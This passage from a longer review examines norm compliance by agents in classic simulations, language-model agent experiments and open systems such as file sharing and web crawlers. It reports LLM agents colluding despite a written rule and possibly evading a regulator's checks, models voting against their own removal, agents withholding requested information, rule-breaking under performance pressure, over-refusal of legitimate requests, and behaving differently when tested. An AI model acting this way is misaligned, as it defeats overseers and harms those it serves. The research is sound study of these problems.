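### Why rebels beat selfish agents

Oddly, the rebellious agents did better than the selfish ones, even though rebels refuse without weighing the consequences. Either the selfish agents calculate poorly, or the score measures something other than what they are trying to achieve.

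This is at least partly because the score counts goals without weighting them by importance. The purchasing agent that publishes its prices gives up secrecy, worth 6, to keep the steel, worth 9. A rebel in its place keeps secrecy and loses the steel. Each loses one goal, so they score the same, although the firm would much prefer the steel. A selfish agent may even lower its score by giving up two minor goals to protect an important one.

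The score also omits rewards. A selfish agent sometimes obeys a norm because the reward helps an important goal, but the formula subtracts whatever the agent gives up and adds nothing for the reward. A score that included rewards and was weighted by importance would give a fairer comparison and might reverse the order.

It is also somewhat unclear what the selfish agents did, because the thesis does not specify whether a punishment or a reward alone is enough reason for them to obey. If the program required both, the selfish agents refused many norms they would have benefited from obeying, and behaved much like the rebellious agents.

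### What the experiments left out

Assuming that punishment is certain favours obedience the most. If the society in the invented example caught only half of its rebels, the rebels' average lead over social agents would grow from one goal to one and a half.

The simulated agents also kept the same strategy throughout, and none used López y López's three measures to choose one, as she suggests agents could. In the invented example, a social agent in a mixed society could satisfy roughly one more goal by becoming a rebel. If every social agent noticed this and switched, they would all satisfy five goals instead of eight. A simulation with learning agents could show whether this happens, how quickly, and whether a few agents remain social.

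Finally, agents in the simulations could not leave their society. López y López predicts that agents that give more than they get will move to other societies, and that selfish and rebellious agents will then do worse. She also treats a low average rate of obedience as a sign that a society may collapse. Both ideas are plausible. In the example, a rebel satisfies eight goals when 75% of the agents are social, but only five once the social agents have gone. However, she tested neither prediction. Her program left out the thesis's rules for joining and staying, and each run contained only one society.

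### Remembering who cheated

The program chose beneficiaries at random, so a social agent couldn't stop helping rebels even if it knew who they were. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, had already tested what happens when agents can identify offenders. Their agents search for food on a grid, and a norm protects each agent's property.

Hales (2002) rebuilt the model and describes its rules in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*. Fifty agents share a grid of 100 squares with 25 items of food. Each agent starts with 40 units of energy, and each item provides 20. Moving one square uses 1 unit. An agent needs two turns to prepare its food before eating it, and a neighbour can attack during that time. Both sides lose 4 units in an attack, and a stronger attacker takes the food. Each item belongs to whichever agent was nearest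 when it appeared.

Respectful agents never attack an agent that is eating its own food. Cheaters attack any agent that has food and isn't stronger than they are. When all the agents were of one type, the average strength score, based on remaining energy, was 5,585 for respectful agents and 4,727 for cheaters. When each type made up half the population, the cheaters did better, as the rebels did in López y López's experiments. The researchers then gave respectful agents a memory. An agent that was attacked while eating its own food marked the attacker as a cheater and stopped respecting that agent's property. In a further version, respectful agents that met also told each other which agents they had marked.

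| What respectful agents can do | Strength of respectful agents | Strength of cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheaters | 2,634 | 5,897 |
| Remember who attacked them | 3,764 | 5,973 |
| Remember, and tell each other | 4,734 | 4,968 |

Memory alone helped the respectful agents but didn't harm the cheaters, because a cheater could still rob each respectful agent once before being recognized. With gossip, one victim could warn many others before they were robbed. Castelfranchi and colleagues conclude that the rapid spread of information is crucial for agents that follow norms to compete with those that don't.

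Even with gossip, cheaters stayed slightly ahead. Hales found that having agents judge whole groups could reverse this. When he divided the population into one group of respectful agents and one of cheaters, a single attack was enough to identify every cheater, and the respectful agents scored 4,559 to the cheaters' 3,730. When he then swapped one agent from each group, both groups soon had a bad reputation, respectful agents stopped respecting each other's property, and the cheaters regained the lead, 4,146 to 3,993.

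In the marketplace, the obvious group would be all of one firm's agents. The firm probably built them alike, so a buyer that caught one hiding its prices could reasonably distrust the others. Grouping agents by industry or country would be riskier, since one offender could ruin the reputation of many honest firms.

Reputations are more reliable in these simulations than they would be in an open system. No new agents arrive and no agent changes its name, so a bad record always stays with the agent that earned it. The agents also never lie about each other. In the marketplace, a firm might gain from spreading false reports about a competitor, and the competitor could never clear its record because marks are permanent in this model.

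### Carrying habits from one society into another

None of these agents belongs to two societies. The closest comparison is a simulation by Horii, Jin and Levitt of joint ventures between Japanese and American construction firms, where people trained under one set of norms may have to work under another. The researchers studied four real joint ventures near San Francisco and used what they saw to adjust an existing program for simulating project teams.

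Horii, Jin and Levitt separated norms about how individuals work, such as whether they seek consensus or decide alone, from norms about how the project is organised. In their simulation, the Japanese style of organisation has more levels of management and more central control than the American style. They combined each way of working with each style of organisation, four levels of task complexity and three levels of team experience. They ran each of the resulting 48 scenarios 100 times with a team of seven.

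Their main measure was hidden work, the time spent coordinating and correcting mistakes on top of the planned work. The figures below are in person-months.

| How closely the tasks depend on each other | Japanese organisation | American organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Each follows another | 14.6 | 12.6 |
| Tasks affect each other in both directions | 26.0 | 21.1 |
| Intensely | 29.2 | 38.2 |

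Horii, Jin and Levitt conclude that the American style suits tasks of low and medium complexity and the Japanese style suits highly complex ones. But in their figures, the Japanese style also has a small advantage for the simplest tasks. They also found that, at medium and high complexity, teams did better under the organisation typical of their own culture. However, changing the organisation made more difference than changing how individuals worked.

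This suggests that an agent can do badly in a society even if the society's norms are sensible and the agent never breaks them. A purchasing agent designed for a marketplace where every decision needs approval might waste time asking for permission in a marketplace where nobody expects it. This delay would make membership less useful to the agent's owner even if the two marketplaces' norms did not contradict each other.

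The simulation is less informative about agents that belong to both societies at once. The program couldn't give members of the same team different habits, so every simulated team worked in either an entirely Japanese or an entirely American way. It also left out the problems that arise when two firms follow different standards, which the researchers had seen on the real projects. The simulated workers couldn't decide to break a norm or learn from their partners. A simulation of an agent facing conflicting norms from a marketplace and a consortium would need to include all of these features and also let the agent leave.

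### A road junction where agents come and go

*Regulation of Open Normative Multiagent Systems*, Mashayekhi's 2016 doctoral dissertation, simulates cars that come and go at a road junction. One of its two systems is Silk, which Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues also presented in a conference paper. In Silk, a central program watches the junction and combines regimentation with norms. It imposes laws that make collisions impossible, and it recommends that cars stop when two are about to enter the junction from different directions. Each car decides whether to follow the recommendation, learns from the result, and passes on what it has learned to similar cars as they arrive.

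Mashayekhi first ran Silk with payoffs that favoured north–south traffic. North–south cars learned to go and east–west cars learned to stop. With payoffs that then treated both directions alike, cars in one direction still learned to go and cars in the other to stop, but which direction went was random. North–south cars got priority in 502 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in 498.

Mashayekhi calls the society with equal payoffs selfish, but its cars face an easier problem than López y López's agents do. When two cars meet and only one stops, each gets 4, regardless of which one stops. If both go, each gets −5, and if both stop, each gets 0. A car that expects the other to go therefore does best by stopping. This makes giving way a coordination norm here, and Silk's success is not evidence that self-interested agents would learn to publish prices or pay taxes.

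Cars took an average of 25.7 time steps with Silk, 7.4% less than the 27.8 they took with traffic lights that respond to waiting cars. But the east–west cars could face long waits in heavy traffic. Mashayekhi therefore let the central program reverse the priority for one step whenever a car had waited too long, and limited how long the traffic lights could stay green. Silk's advantage grew to 16.2%, partly because the limit raised the traffic lights' average to 29.4 steps. Silk's own average fell to 24.7.

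The dissertation's other system, Cha, has no central program. In one test, north–south traffic was 30% heavier, and cars learned to give it priority. When Mashayekhi reversed the traffic pattern after 40,000 steps, the norm reversed within about 10,000 steps. Cha can therefore replace a norm that no longer suits the traffic, unlike a fixed set of rules.

Cha's cars can also be given a simulated form of guilt. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020), a car with priority loses utility if the other car has waited much longer, until it learns to give way. In the dissertation's test, guilt slightly shortened the longest delays. With guilt, 99.9% of delays lasted no more than five steps, compared with six without it. The designer put guilt into every car, but in an open system, an owner in a hurry could leave it out and also have the car exaggerate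 how long it had waited.

Departures at the junction don't test López y López's prediction either. Cars leave because they have crossed, regardless of how the other cars treated them, and a car that always has to stop can't move to a fairer junction.

### When the author also chooses the rules

In a chapter on simulating norms, Balke, Cranefield and colleagues describe a model as a new object that is simpler to study than the original but shares some of its properties. The researchers who built these simulations chose which properties to include and wrote the agents' strategies, so some results follow almost directly from those choices. Mashayekhi gave north–south cars higher payoffs for going, and they learned to go. Similarly, societies of rebels obey no norms, as one would expect.

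Other results are harder to foresee from the rules, such as gossip bringing respectful agents almost level with cheaters, or a swap of two agents out of fifty undoing the advantage of judging by groups. Simulations are most useful for results like these, because they can expose gaps in arguments that sound convincing. For example, López y López found that a society of selfish agents did worse than a society of social ones, although it seems obvious that an agent that always looks after its own interests will do better than one that always obeys.

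Rebuilding a simulation can show which results depend on details that seemed unimportant. In the original food model, all the agents acted at the same moment. Saam and Harrer (1999), in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, made them act one after another, and Hales picked them at random. In Hales's version, a population of agents that attack whenever they can made 15,943 attacks, up from 9,235 in the original, while a population of respectful agents made only 940, down from 3,018. Populations made up only of respectful agents were still the strongest, but in mixed populations respectful agents still fell behind cheaters. With gossip, the cheaters' lead was 437 instead of 234. The ranking stayed the same but the sizes of the gaps changed, so a marketplace shouldn't use such figures to set its fines.

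Hales also warns that he did not try to check the model's assumptions against any real society. The same caution applies to López y López's experiments, which show what happens if agents use her strategies and every violation leads to one of her randomly drawn punishments. She fixed the proportion of rebels before each run, so the experiments can't show how many a real marketplace would attract.

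## Experiments with language-model agents

The researchers who built the simulations wrote each agent's strategy, so they knew in advance that a rebel would refuse every norm. An agent that runs on a large language model has no strategy written for it. Its owner gives the model a prompt, which is instructions and information in ordinary language, and the model replies with what the agent will do. How the model weighs a norm against a goal depends on its training, and even its developers can't look this up in the program, so researchers have to measure it by putting agents under a norm and counting how often they comply.

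*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that norms for language models are mostly written as general principles, whereas norms in earlier systems were usually formal statements that everyone agreed on beforehand. A marketplace could add a sentence to the purchasing agent's prompt telling it to publish the prices it pays, but it would then need to know whether that instruction is enough to make the agent comply.

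### A market with and without a regulator

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) sets up a market with two firms that can both make two goods, A and B. A separate agent runs each firm, with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. In every round, the agents choose how much of each good to make, and the more they make in total, the lower the price. One firm makes A more cheaply and the other makes B more cheaply. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and they can keep notes.

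The firms earn more if they divide the market between them. The experiment builds on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm can make one good for $40 a unit and another for $50, and the good that is cheaper for one firm is the more expensive one for the other. Each good's price is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it the two firms make. If each firm chooses its best response to the other, both goods sell for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, the usual benchmark for competition between firms that choose quantities. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, both goods sell for $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Either firm could then gain another $200 in a single round by also selling some of the other's good, so the arrangement lasts only as long as neither does.

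Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. One had no rule against collusion. In another, the prompt contained a written notice that prohibited firms from coordinating quantities, specialising in particular products or restricting output. The notice mentioned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions but didn't specify a penalty.

In the remaining condition, a program acted as a regulator. It checked the public figures for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one good, and responded with a warning, then fines, then a suspension. The fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could produce nothing for several rounds. A firm could restore its standing by avoiding suspicious patterns for long enough. Each round, both agents received a notice with their own status and the other firm's.

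The researchers sorted the results into five tiers, based on how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each good, compared with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. In tier 0, neither measure was above its equilibrium level, and in tier 1 they were only slightly above. A run reached tier 4, severe collusion, if specialisation was more than 150% above equilibrium, dominance was more than 80% above it, or both were somewhat lower but still high. A complete division of the market falls in tier 4 because, by Lin and colleagues' figures, it puts specialisation 267% above equilibrium and dominance 86% above it.

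The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three of the six pairings, both firms used the same model, and in the other three they used different ones. Each pairing played 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition.

| Result | No rule | Written rule | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
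| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written rule had no consistent effect on the average tier. When both firms used Grok-4 Fast, it lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40, but when both used GPT-5 Mini, the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The regulator lowered the average in all six pairings, to between 1.53 and 2.07.

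A social agent, in López y López's terms, would have obeyed the written rule. These agents behaved more like pressured ones, which comply with a conflicting norm only if they would lose more from the punishment than from complying. Even the lowest fine would take $630 of a firm's $1,800, while dividing the market gains it only $356. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the regulator around this comparison, using the same deterrence condition as before.

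But the agents were not very good at avoiding punishment. The regulator issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had none of these. An agent that calculated well and expected the regulator to catch it would have stopped breaking the rules after a warning.

### What the fines can't explain by themselves

Besides punishing firms, the regulator sent them notices that included advice to diversify across goods and the number of clean rounds they still needed. The written rule prohibited specialising but provided no feedback. Some agents may have diversified because of the advice rather than the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could have tested this with a condition that had the same notices but no fines.

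The regulator also punished the patterns that the tiers measure, so a firm could lower its tier without competing any harder. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each good. The total for each good is 60, so customers pay $70, the same as when the firms divide the market. Each firm earns $1,500, more than it would by competing. But neither firm specialises or dominates a good, so the run falls in tier 0, which means no collusion. The regulator might still have noticed that the two firms' quantities stayed suspiciously similar, which was another of its warning signs.

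Total profit was 16% lower with the regulator than with no rule, but this doesn't show that customers benefited, because fines reduce profit even when prices stay high. Average prices would be a better measure.

The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers chose the regulator's settings after trial runs in which they discarded versions that failed to reduce severe collusion, whereas the written rule had one fixed wording. They ran the final tests only after fixing the settings, so the regulator's results aren't just a lucky selection. Still, a better-written rule might have worked better. The experiment gives good evidence that this package of notices, advice and fines works better than this particular written rule, and weaker evidence that the fines were responsible.

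### Games in which nobody sets a goal

The firms' agents had been told to maximise profit and may have colluded simply because they were following that instruction. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) left such instructions out. They told their agents the rules of a game and what had happened in earlier rounds, but not what to try to achieve.

In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members of the group, whether or not they had contributed. In a group of seven, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, so it did best by contributing nothing, although everyone did better if everyone contributed.

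Before contributing, each agent chose which of two groups to join. In one group, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost the giver one and took three from the recipient. The other group allowed neither. The table gives results for some of the models and for people in an earlier, similar experiment. Free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

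| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 92.9% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |

The last four rows are for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning pushes models towards choices that are sensible for the individual and bad for the group. Their comparison between types of model supports this, but those models differ in many ways besides reasoning. When o3-mini reasoned more, its contributions rose, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 tokens to 37.0, below the 40 that agents would have received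 if nobody had contributed. Punishments may explain the lower payoff, since they destroy tokens.

The models also enforced norms differently from people, who punished more often than they rewarded. Every model did the opposite, and GPT-4o hardly punished anyone. A society that relies on its members to punish offenders could therefore have trouble enforcing its norms if those members run on models like these, even when the members follow the norms themselves.

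GovSim is a well-known set of simulations from 2024 in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource, mostly because the rest couldn't reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

Newer models still often fail. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five agents in charge of a fishery for 12 rounds, using eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each agent needed seven fish a round, or 35 in total, and a full lake could replace 50. Yet the agents got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs.

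In another condition, agents could write laws as short programs, for instance to limit catches, and vote on them. This raised the success rate to 75.0%, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, the laws barely helped, raising the success rate from 0% to 2.5%.

When there were too few fish, the group could survive by removing a member. Agents often proposed laws to do this but rarely passed them. Before each vote, agents saw a preview of the law's effects, and across all the lakes, laws whose preview named the agent to be removed passed only 1.6% of the time. Seven of the eight models were less likely to vote for their own law if the preview showed that it would remove them rather than another agent. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own laws 85% of the time when they removed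 another agent and 3% when they removed itself.

This looks like self-interest that nobody had asked for, but it was easy to change. In a separate test with a fixed law, rewording one sentence in the prompt raised agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Agents passed the same law 8% of the time when the preview named a victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects.

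In this experiment, turning on extended reasoning raised the group's success rate with the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and in every successful run the agents had removed at least one member. Starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units raised success by the same amount, nearly always without removing anyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation, and Rehm's results suggest that it doesn't reliably prevent cooperation either.

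### Self-interested or merely obedient?

A personal goal, as defined earlier, can come from an agent's owner. An agent prompted to maximise profit is therefore self-interested, and the marketplace's operators can expect it to break rules that cost its owner money. It may not matter to them whether the agent wants anything.

Whether an agent is merely obedient or has inclinations of its own matters more to the owner, because an obedient agent would stop colluding when told to and the other might not. The distinction also affects how to interpret the firms' response to the written rule. The rule and the instruction to maximise profit were in the same prompt, so the agents may have seen two conflicting instructions and followed the one that seemed more important. That would be closer to the automated secretary facing two conflicting norms of the consortium than to a firm that knowingly puts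 profit above the law.

Language-model agents do not always cooperate when told to, even when they would lose nothing by it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with ten agents that needed information from one another to complete tasks. An agent that sent information kept its own copy, and all the agents were instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A program that always asked for what it needed and sent what others requested completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, those on o3-mini 50% and those on o3 17%.

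To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program sent the information automatically, o3's score rose to 95%, so its agents could do the tasks. When a program made the requests and the agents only had to respond, o3 scored 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. They draw the same conclusion about o3-mini, whose score fell to 17% in this test. That is harder to reconcile with its behaviour in ordinary play, where it answered 95% of requests. The automatic requests may have changed its behaviour in some other way.

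An agent that disobeys instructions by withholding help it could give at no loss to itself isn't self-interested in the usual sense, because it gains nothing. The agents' written reasoning suggests that some of them treated the task as a competition, though Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice. The instruction to help had failed with the uncooperative models, but a small bonus for sending information made them share more.

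Another way to separate obedience from self-interest is to vary how directly the owner asks for a violation. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Miles Li, 2025) does this in 40 workplace scenarios where a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. The agent is told outright to produce the result in one version of each scenario and is only pressured to meet the target in the other, where breaking the rule is more clearly its own decision. Across both versions, 12 models broke rules at rates from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most did so in at least a quarter of cases.

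Some of those models later judged their own actions to be unethical, so they could recognise the rule and still break it. The same model can vote to save itself or to remove itself, depending on one sentence in its prompt. The label "self-interested" would therefore be misleading if it suggested a fixed character, and it is safer to say that an agent is self-interested in a particular setting with a particular prompt.

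### Bargaining for an owner

In the formal models, an agent acts competently for its owner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, tested this assumption in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. For example, a customer might want particular dishes from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions and compare offers to find the restaurant that offered all of this at the lowest price. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

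When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves or were given longer lists of results. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

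Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found, and all the models tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. A purchasing agent with this habit would overpay for steel even if its interests matched the firm's. The marketplace would have a similar problem judging compliance, since an agent might fail to publish a price by mistake.

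Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real owners and real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a budget of $100. The agents bargained with each other for a week without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and afterwards the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted for the exchange. In two runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, noticeable differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold one lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold it for $35.

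The owners mostly didn't notice the difference between the two models and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Owners in an open system may therefore have trouble telling whether an agent serves them well, even after seeing all its deals.

The instructions agents received mattered less than the model they ran on. Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice to colleagues, but aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by the employees who gave them. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The market was also friendly, since the participants were colleagues, and the agents had no rules they could gain much by breaking. A firm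 that stood to lose a large contract might write much more forceful instructions.

### Agents with two sets of demands

An agent that bargains for an owner also has to talk to the other side, and language models have generally learned to help whoever they are talking to. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how 13 models handle this conflict. In one scenario, an agent is selling a car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, then threatens to leave. The agent should keep the owner's minimum secret and hold its position. It should still help when the owner makes a reasonable request, such as for a summary of their notes.

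Nine of the models failed in fewer than 20% of tests. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing legitimate requests rather than by revealing secrets. An agent like this would keep the purchasing firm's prices secret but would be useless to the firm.

Li and Shi also tried giving the models a written list of seven rules in order of priority, which resembles BOID's fixed ranking. Changes that reduced leaks led to more refusals, and vice versa. None of their methods got both rates low at once. A fixed order seems to have the same weakness here as in the formal models, where it could also make an agent protect a secret at any cost.

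These experiments don't put an agent under two societies' norms at once. The buyer in the car sale applies pressure but has no authority over the agent, and agents in the public-goods game belong to one group at a time. An experimenter could test such a conflict directly by giving a language model the purchasing agent's figures for the marketplace and the consortium, then raising the marketplace's penalty in steps. By the earlier calculation, the model should refuse to publish at first, but leave the consortium and publish once the penalty reaches 2.

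A language-model agent might follow what others do. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents divided ten units at a time after seeing an invented history of how others had divided them. When the history showed members of both groups favouring their own, agents tended to do the same. When it showed everyone splitting evenly, favouritism nearly disappeared. When it showed the agents' own group favouring the other group, every model also favoured the other group.

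One model gave its own group 5.6 units more than the other group after seeing a history in which groups favoured themselves. The difference was 5.0 when it saw only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it saw only its own, so it was copying the others. This behaviour resembles López y López's strategy of simple imitation. A purchasing agent that imitated others in this way would publish its prices in a marketplace where other buyers did, and keep them secret in a consortium where nobody published. It would have little to guide it when a purchase belonged to both the marketplace and the consortium.

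### Whether older definitions of a norm still apply

All these experiments use ideas that researchers developed for agents they designed themselves. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that definitions from normative multi-agent systems don't fit language models. Researchers in that field usually say that a norm has emerged when a fixed share of agents, anywhere from 35% to 100%, has adopted a behaviour through a mechanism the researchers specified in advance, such as learning or punishment. This is reasonable if they built the agents. But nobody specified how a language model responds to norms, and researchers who look only for human-like mechanisms could miss others.

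Anagnou and Salge propose defining norms by behaviour alone. A pattern of behaviour is a norm if agents keep it going by rewarding or punishing each other, and if similar groups could have settled on a different pattern. Rewards and punishments work only if the agents have a stake, something they act as if they care about. To test for a norm, an experimenter can remove the agents' means of affecting each other's stakes and see whether the pattern disappears. The experimenter can also run the system repeatedly to see whether the pattern varies. The priority rule at Mashayekhi's junction would pass this second test, since either direction of traffic could end up with priority. The race among trading firms to react fastest would not, because competition in such markets always pushes firms towards the highest possible speed.

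Anagnou and Salge also distinguish between stakes that come from the prompt and stakes that a model has picked up in training. They object that many experiments supply the stakes and so can't reveal the ones that models already have. The objection applies to the market with the regulator, where profit mattered to the agents because they were instructed to value it. It applies much less to the public-goods game, where o1-mini was not instructed to keep its tokens.

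The objection is stronger against the older theory's models of how agents decide than against its account of norms. The marketplace's rule is still a norm in the sense used here, because it has addressees, a context and a normative goal whether a formal program or a language model reads it. A researcher can say that a language model behaves as if secrecy were worth 6, but the figure would be an estimate from the model's choices, and a different prompt might change it.

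Anagnou and Salge's definition concerns patterns that agents maintain among themselves, so it doesn't clearly cover a rule that an outside regulator imposes on two firms. It may be more useful for studying the customs that develop among buyers than for deciding whether buyers follow the marketplace's rules.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes the more sweeping argument that systems built on optimisation can follow rules but can never be governed by norms. Norms in this sense require judgement, and no finite list of rules could cover every case. An example is the norm against asserting things without enough evidence. If the argument is right, it matters for vague requirements such as dealing fairly with suppliers, but much less for a rule about publishing prices, because the marketplace can check whether an agent has published them.

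### Older and smaller models

The three models in the market with the regulator were small, fast versions, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The evidence doesn't suggest that compliance rises or falls steadily with a model's ability. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between general ability and performance on their cooperative task, though they tested only eight models, too few to rule one out. Li and Shi found that Qwen3-32B could separate the owner's requests from the other side's, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B refused too much. They attribute such differences to how developers train each release.

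Skill at bargaining probably carries over. Opus did better than Haiku for its owners, and I see no obvious reason why a stronger model would do worse. Greater skill could make a regulator's job harder, since a stronger agent might discover that making 30 units of each good keeps the price at $70 without showing any specialisation. It might also calculate fines better and stop at the first warning. Repeating the experiment with stronger models, and measuring prices as well as tiers, could show which of these happens.

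Stronger models may also be better at recognising experiments. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that a model can change its behaviour when it infers that it is being tested. A purchasing agent might publish every price in a trial but hide them once the firm's money was at stake, and the marketplace's operators would discover this only by monitoring real purchases.

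## Observation of open systems in use

Monitoring real systems is harder than running an experiment, because nobody controls the conditions and many violations leave no trace. But it shows what programs do when their owners have something to gain. The web is an obvious place to look. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) point out that web use crosses national jurisdictions and that nobody can centrally control all the agents on the web.

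The table compares file-sharing networks, crawlers that collect web pages, and an AI agent that shops on Amazon.

| | File sharing | Web crawling | Shopping on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal goal | Download files | Collect pages for a search engine or an AI model | Buy what the customer wants |
| Normative goal | Offer files to others | Stay out of pages the site has closed | Identify itself as an agent, and stay out if Amazon says so |
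| Enforcement | None on Gnutella, slower downloads on BitTorrent | None in the rule itself, though sites can block visitors | Technical blocks and lawsuits |
| Cost of leaving | Losing access to the files | Losing the site's pages | Losing access to Amazon's store |

### File sharing

Gnutella, a file-sharing network released in 2000, had no central server. Each user's program passed search requests on to its neighbours, and any program with a matching file could reply and send it. The network depended on users offering files, but a user who offered none could still download, and saved the bandwidth that uploads would have used.

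Adar and Huberman, in *Free Riding on Gnutella* (2000), sampled traffic on the Gnutella file-sharing network for 24 hours. Almost 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all search responses. They warned that free riding could eventually make such systems collapse.

Game theory predicts free riding when a cooperation norm has no punishment, so the 30% of users who shared are harder to explain than the 70% who didn't. Traffic data can't show why users did or didn't share. Sharing may have been only a small burden for those who did, or they may have wanted the network to survive. Some users in both groups may have kept their program's default settings without ever making a decision.

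BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, gave users a reason to upload. It splits a file into pieces, so people can share the pieces they have while they download the rest. Each program sends pieces mainly to the few others that are currently sending it the most, and it reconsiders this choice every few seconds, so a user who uploads nothing can expect slower downloads. Each program also regularly sends some pieces to another chosen at random, which helps newcomers get started.

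This resembles López y López's strategy of reciprocation, except that the punishment comes within seconds and needs no long record of past behaviour. A user who leaves and returns under a new name has no bad reputation to escape. The method suits a network where people come and go, but it works only because both sides want something from each other at the same moment. A steel buyer who publishes prices gets nothing back from the other buyers immediately, so the method would be hard to use in the marketplace.

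BitTorrent's incentive to upload also has limits. A user who has the whole file needs nothing more from the others and can leave. Locher and colleagues, in *Free Riding in BitTorrent Is Cheap* (2006), built a program that never uploaded and still downloaded quickly, partly by contacting many other users and collecting the free pieces meant for newcomers. But free riders on BitTorrent had to find or write a different program, whereas on Gnutella they only had to leave their shared folder empty.

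### Crawlers and a rule without a penalty

A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs, called crawlers, may read which of its pages. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, codified it in 2022. The file works only if crawlers request and obey it, and the protocol has no penalty for those that don't.

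Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy Duke University website every two weeks. The original version, which served as a baseline, closed only three parts of the site. In the next version, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests. Another version closed everything except one section, and the last closed the whole site, but both exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines such as Google.

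The table gives the share of behaviour that complied with each rule for some of the bot types in the study. Requests for the robots.txt file always counted as compliant.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Keep to one section | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, which fetch pages for a user | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers, which collect training data | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
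| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
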